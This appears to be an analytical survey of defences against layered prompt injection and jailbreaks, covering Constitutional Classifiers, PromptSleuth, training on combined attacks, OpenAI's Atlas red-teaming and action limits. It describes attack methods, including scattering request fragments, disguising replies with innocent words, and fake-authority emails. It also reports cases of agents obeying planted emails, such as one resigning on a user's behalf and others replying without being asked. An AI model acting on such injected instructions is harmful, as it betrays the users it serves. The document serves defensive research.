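Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers write rules, called the constitution, about which content is acceptable. They use these rules to generate training examples for the classifiers. The first version, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. It refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to the computing needed.

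*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past separate prompt and reply classifiers. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through harmless material, such as computer code, and asks the model to put them together, so the prompt classifier finds no complete request. In the other, the model replaces revealing words in its reply with innocent ones, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The reply classifier doesn't have the prompt, so it can't identify what the words stand for.

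These attacks can leave the attacker with less accurate answers. Two that combined scattered requests with disguised replies cut Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the difference between the two scores suggests attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

One proposed defence, an exchange classifier, first examines the prompt alone, then checks the reply alongside the prompt in small batches as the model writes it. A request split into scattered pieces often becomes recognisable when the model starts to reassemble it, and the classifier can use the prompt to interpret a reply written in code.

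The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the earlier pair. To reduce this, the researchers had a smaller classifier check all the traffic and send about 10% of it to a larger one. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe adds almost no computing because the model has already done most of the computation. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the final score for those exchanges combines both results.

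The probe suits disguised prompts because it works from the model's own processing of the text and so has a smaller representation gap than a separate scanner. It also tends to make different mistakes from separate classifiers. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, combining the probe with one separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers.

The table compares four systems that Anthropic tested with human red-teamers. The first is its own later version of the 2025 design, with a much lower refusal rate than the original:

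| System | Computing needed | Red-team queries | High-risk weaknesses | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe with a second classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a high-risk weakness if it obtains answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Four attacks on the first system obtained answers to all eight questions, as did one on the exchange classifier. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found no attack that obtained answers to all eight.

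The savings in computing are large and clear, but the evidence on robustness is weaker. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 weaknesses on average, so finding only one in the final system doesn't show that it is stronger. Together, the three systems that judge whole exchanges had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers. This is better evidence for judging whole exchanges, although the systems protected different models and the test questions changed between exercises.

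The final system also had a slightly higher refusal rate than the two designs before it. Its rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month in which it scored real traffic without blocking anything. This is an average over all users, and biologists may well face a higher rate, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

Probes for detecting prompt injection can raise far more false alarms. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a standard probe flagged 80% of conversations that matched the attacked ones but contained no injection. Adding conversations like these to the training data reduced this to 17%.

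Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage Constitutional Classifiers system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Boundary Point Jailbreaking later defeated an Anthropic scanner that examined whole exchanges. Constitutional Classifiers also cover only a few subjects, so most prompt injections are outside their scope.

### Judging the task instead of the wording

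A scanner that inspects a document without knowing the user's request can easily mistake ordinary instructions for an attack. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), a small Meta classifier caught 90% of injections but also flagged 69% of harmless retrieved text, much of it how-to material. *AlignSentinel* (2026) addresses this by separating instructions that conflict with the application's task from those that fit it.

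Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *PromptSleuth*, base their detector on a similar idea. Attackers can change their wording endlessly, they argue, but a prompt injection always adds an unauthorised task. PromptSleuth uses a language model to look for that task in three steps:

1. It summarises the system prompt and the user's input as short tasks of two to five words, such as "manage email" or "send API token".
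2. It labels each requested task as related or unrelated to the permitted ones.
3. It groups the related tasks and flags the whole input if any task is left over.

The summary is meant to remove the framing that hides an attack. It could reduce a plea, a threat and an official-sounding notice to the same request for a token.

The detector's instructions may be flawed because they require it to flag an input if any requested task is unrelated to any permitted task. An assistant for email and calendars would then flag a calendar request because it is unrelated to email. The paper's formal algorithm avoids this by flagging only a task that is unrelated to every other task, but two injected tasks that are related to each other could then pass.

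Wang and colleagues built a benchmark with three tiers. The easy tier uses established attacks, the medium tier adds newer ones such as emotional appeals, and the hard tier mixes techniques in prompts that contain several tasks. PromptArmor, an earlier defence that also uses a language model, missed 4% of attacks in the easy tier, 12% in the medium tier and 35% in the hard tier. The hard tier adds tasks as well as techniques, so these results don't isolate the effect of combining techniques.

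The published results for PromptSleuth combine all three tiers. The table also gives results for AgentDojo, an independent test of assistants that use software tools:

| Defence | Own benchmark: false positives | Own benchmark: attacks missed | AgentDojo: false positives | AgentDojo: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini | 0.08% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| PromptSleuth with GPT-4.1-mini | 14.5% | 0.09% | 2.9% | 5.3% |
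| PromptArmor | 9.3% | 8.3% | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| DataSentinel | 5.0% | 66.7% | 0.01% | 48.8% |

If these figures are right, PromptSleuth handled layered inputs very well. Even if the hard tier contained only a tenth of the attacks and all of the misses, the GPT-5-mini version would have missed just 0.7% of that tier's attacks.

However, some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. DataSentinel missed 0%, 55% and 28% of attacks in the three tiers but 66.7% on the whole benchmark, and the overall rate can't be higher than the highest tier's rate. In the medium tier, some of the simpler defences apparently flagged every harmless prompt while missing at least 88% of attacks. Reversing their verdicts would catch at least 88% of attacks with no false alarms, so there may be an error in the scoring.

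PromptSleuth is also fastest with one model and most accurate with another. With GPT-4.1-mini, a check took 1.78 seconds, only slightly longer than the simplest possible query. Wang and colleagues recommend this version for its balance of speed, accuracy and price, but it flagged one in seven harmless prompts on their benchmark. Using GPT-5-mini nearly eliminated those false positives, but each check took 13.61 seconds.

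The main objection concerns attacks that stay within the permitted task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant told to book the most expensive hotel instead of the cheapest. Both are hotel bookings, so a short summary may omit the difference. *The Devil is in the Context* describes a real demonstration in which an attacker disguised an injection as a software bug report, which an AI agent that handles such reports is supposed to investigate.

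Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested eight other defences on this kind of attack in *PIArena*. The user asked a factual question, and the attacker planted false information in the documents the model would use to answer it. The attack succeeded 81% of the time without a defence, 82% with PromptArmor, and 81% with PIGuard, a trained classifier. The only defence that stopped nearly all these attacks also stopped the assistant from answering any questions correctly when there was no attack.

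Knowing the user's request doesn't guarantee better detection either. *Passing the Test You Trained On* found that language models judging with this information caught 54% to 78% of injections at a 1% false positive rate, fewer than the best dedicated detectors. In a separate test, one judge caught 1% of the injections related to the user's task. Giving the request to a small classifier cut its detection from 20.1% to 9.0% at the same false positive rate. PromptSleuth divides the judgement into smaller steps, which may help, but an independent test would have to confirm that.

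### Training models on combined attacks

Developers can also train the model itself to resist layered prompts. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), an early systematic attempt, collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations, partly by hand and partly with GPT-4, and combined them into new attacks. It used the results to build WildJailbreak, a public training set that pairs attacks with suitable replies. The set also contains harmless requests written in the style of attacks, so that a model doesn't learn to refuse every role-play or strange format.

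Training on combinations is meant to address the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described, but a model may learn the examples instead of the principle. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with a small Meta scanner. It missed 59% of the attacks in one set before extra training and none afterwards. When they changed the content of the attacks but kept their structure, the retrained scanner missed 85 out of 100.

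To defend the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click and type on a user's behalf, OpenAI keeps producing new attacks against it. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly tries a task and receives a reward for success.

While planning an attack, the attacker sends a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against the draft and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft and can repeat the process several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders, who don't have access to the agent's full reasoning.

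In one attack it found, a planted email told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. Other attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps.

OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that still work, and had already released one such version to all Atlas users. It also uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. This is closer to a real contest between attackers and defenders than training on a fixed collection of attacks, but OpenAI doesn't report success rates from before and after the training, the false positive rate or how much computing the method requires. It presents the method as a way to make attacks harder and more expensive, and says prompt injection will probably never be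 fully solved.

Training against injections can have unwanted effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, compared a Llama model with SecAlign-70B, a version trained to resist injections. They asked both to summarise emails, some of which claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. Although the user had not asked for replies, Llama replied to 54% of these emails and SecAlign to 88%.

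Llama and SecAlign both correctly sent nothing in response to 4,300 injections from the LLMail-Inject competition. But when the researchers also told them to report suspicious content, Llama reported 90% of the injections and SecAlign only 55%. This may be because SecAlign's training taught it to disregard familiar forms of attack without teaching it to judge who had authorised an action. The comparison covers only one training method, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's method has the same effect.

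### Limiting what a deceived model can do

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that developers should expect some attacks to succeed. As models became less likely to obey crude commands, attackers turned to social engineering. Detecting a malicious email then becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI says scanners placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch such attacks.

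Its example is an email injection that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email appears to follow up on a meeting about a company restructuring. Among ordinary tasks for the reader, it mentions an employee's name and address, claims that the assistant has full authorisation and asks the assistant to submit the details to a supposed compliance system. The prompt is layered because it combines a business setting, false authority and a routine-looking request. It contains no encoding and no order to ignore earlier instructions.

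In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about the new employee process. OpenAI advises Atlas users against such broad requests because they make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. OpenAI doesn't say how many trials it ran or how a narrower request would have affected the rate.

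Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian provide some support for the argument about scanners. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant had authority to act or made a neutral request. Two Meta classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Meta didn't design them for this task, and a claim of authority may be true, so the test shows the limits of judging an email alone more than a fault in the classifiers. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, two scanners and a language-model judge detected between 7% and 37% of indirect attacks on agents.

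OpenAI bases its alternative on a comparison with customer service. A company that lets employees issue refunds expects some customers to lie, so it caps the refunds and flags suspicious cases. For AI agents, OpenAI looks for combinations of a source, which gives an attacker a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. For example, an email from a stranger is a source, and sending data to another website is a sink.

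A control called Safe Url checks whether the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to try another way to do the task. Similar checks cover page visits and bookmarks in Atlas and searches in Deep Research. Small apps that ChatGPT creates run in a restricted environment that asks for consent before any unexpected communication.

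OpenAI reports that the model's training stops most attacks of this type and that Safe Url handles the rest. It gives no figures for how many transfers Safe Url misses or how often the tool interrupts legitimate work. Each confirmation takes the user's time, and a user who receives many may approve one without reading it. Controls on transfers also don't prevent harm that involves no transfer, such as a false answer based on a planted document.

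Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise a more general objection, arguing informally that any fixed rule will either block some legitimate requests or let some attacks through. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and claims that the head of department has approved it. A rule that ignores such claims will block refunds that really were approved, and a rule that accepts them will let an attacker invent an approval. The argument holds only if the agent has no way to check the claim. An agent that can ask the user, or look up the approval in a system the attacker can't change, could avoid both errors, though checking would add some delay.

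### What scanners still contribute

Scanners are still useful despite OpenAI's argument. Many of the injections found on public websites are plain text, and scanners handle the cruder ones well. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) found that pattern-based detectors caught 95% to 100% of explicit orders to override instructions or steal data, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect attacks.

Geng and colleagues measured what happens when attackers adapt. They compared a bare injected request with Liu and colleagues' Combined Attack, and with an attack that another language model kept rewriting. If the defence detected the prompt, the rewriter made it less conspicuous. If the target model ignored it, the rewriter made it more commanding. The table gives average attack success rates over 13 datasets, using a small open model as the target:

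| Defence | Bare request | Combined Attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 72% | 99% |
| PromptGuard | 30% | 25% | 92% |
| PIGuard | 27% | 22% | 79% |
| DataSentinel | 26% | 12% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 50% | 58% | 92% |

Without a defence, combining techniques made the attack more successful. With any of the three dedicated detectors in place, the Combined Attack succeeded less often than the bare request. Its stock phrases seem to have increased detection by more than they increased obedience. The adaptive attack beat both because it could balance avoiding detection against getting the model to obey. Attacks succeeded less often against DataSentinel, but it also lowered the assistant's average score on its normal tasks from 74% to 55% when there was no attack.

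A scanner therefore blocks many simple attacks and makes a serious attacker work harder. Blocked attempts also alert the operator that somebody is probing the system, which is a reason to restrict what the agent may do. OpenAI itself offers developers a scanner, described in *Prompt Injection Detection*, that checks whether an agent's planned use of a tool matches the user's goal. The planned action is more concrete evidence than the wording of an email.

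### The codeword email under each defence

None of the studies tested the codeword email, but their methods suggest which of its layers each defence would expose:

| Defence | Layer it would expose | How the attack could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The disguised payload, if the disguise is hidden text or a known encoding | The payload is a riddle in ordinary words |
| Exchange classifier | The payload, when the codeword begins to appear in the reply | The classifier covers only dangerous subjects |
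| PromptSleuth | The false notice about confidentiality, as a task unrelated to email | The summary reduces everything to "reply to email" |
| Training on combined attacks | The false notice, if the model has learned that an email can't change the developer's rules | The combination differs too much from the training examples |
| Limits on actions | The payload, when the assistant tries to send the codeword to an outsider | The user mistakes the codeword for a quiz answer and approves the reply |

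The exchange classifier would need new training, because Anthropic's version isn't designed to flag a codeword. With the right rules, it could catch replies that a simple search would miss. If the email asked for the codeword spelled backwards as part of the quiz, a search of the reply for the codeword would fail, but a classifier given both the email and the reply could match the reversed word to the request.

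No defence in the table identifies the frantic plea as an attack, which an honest organiser could also have written. Limits on actions can work without detecting it. The developer could have the software block any reply to an outsider that contains the codeword, or keep the codeword out of the system prompt so that a deceived assistant could not reveal it.
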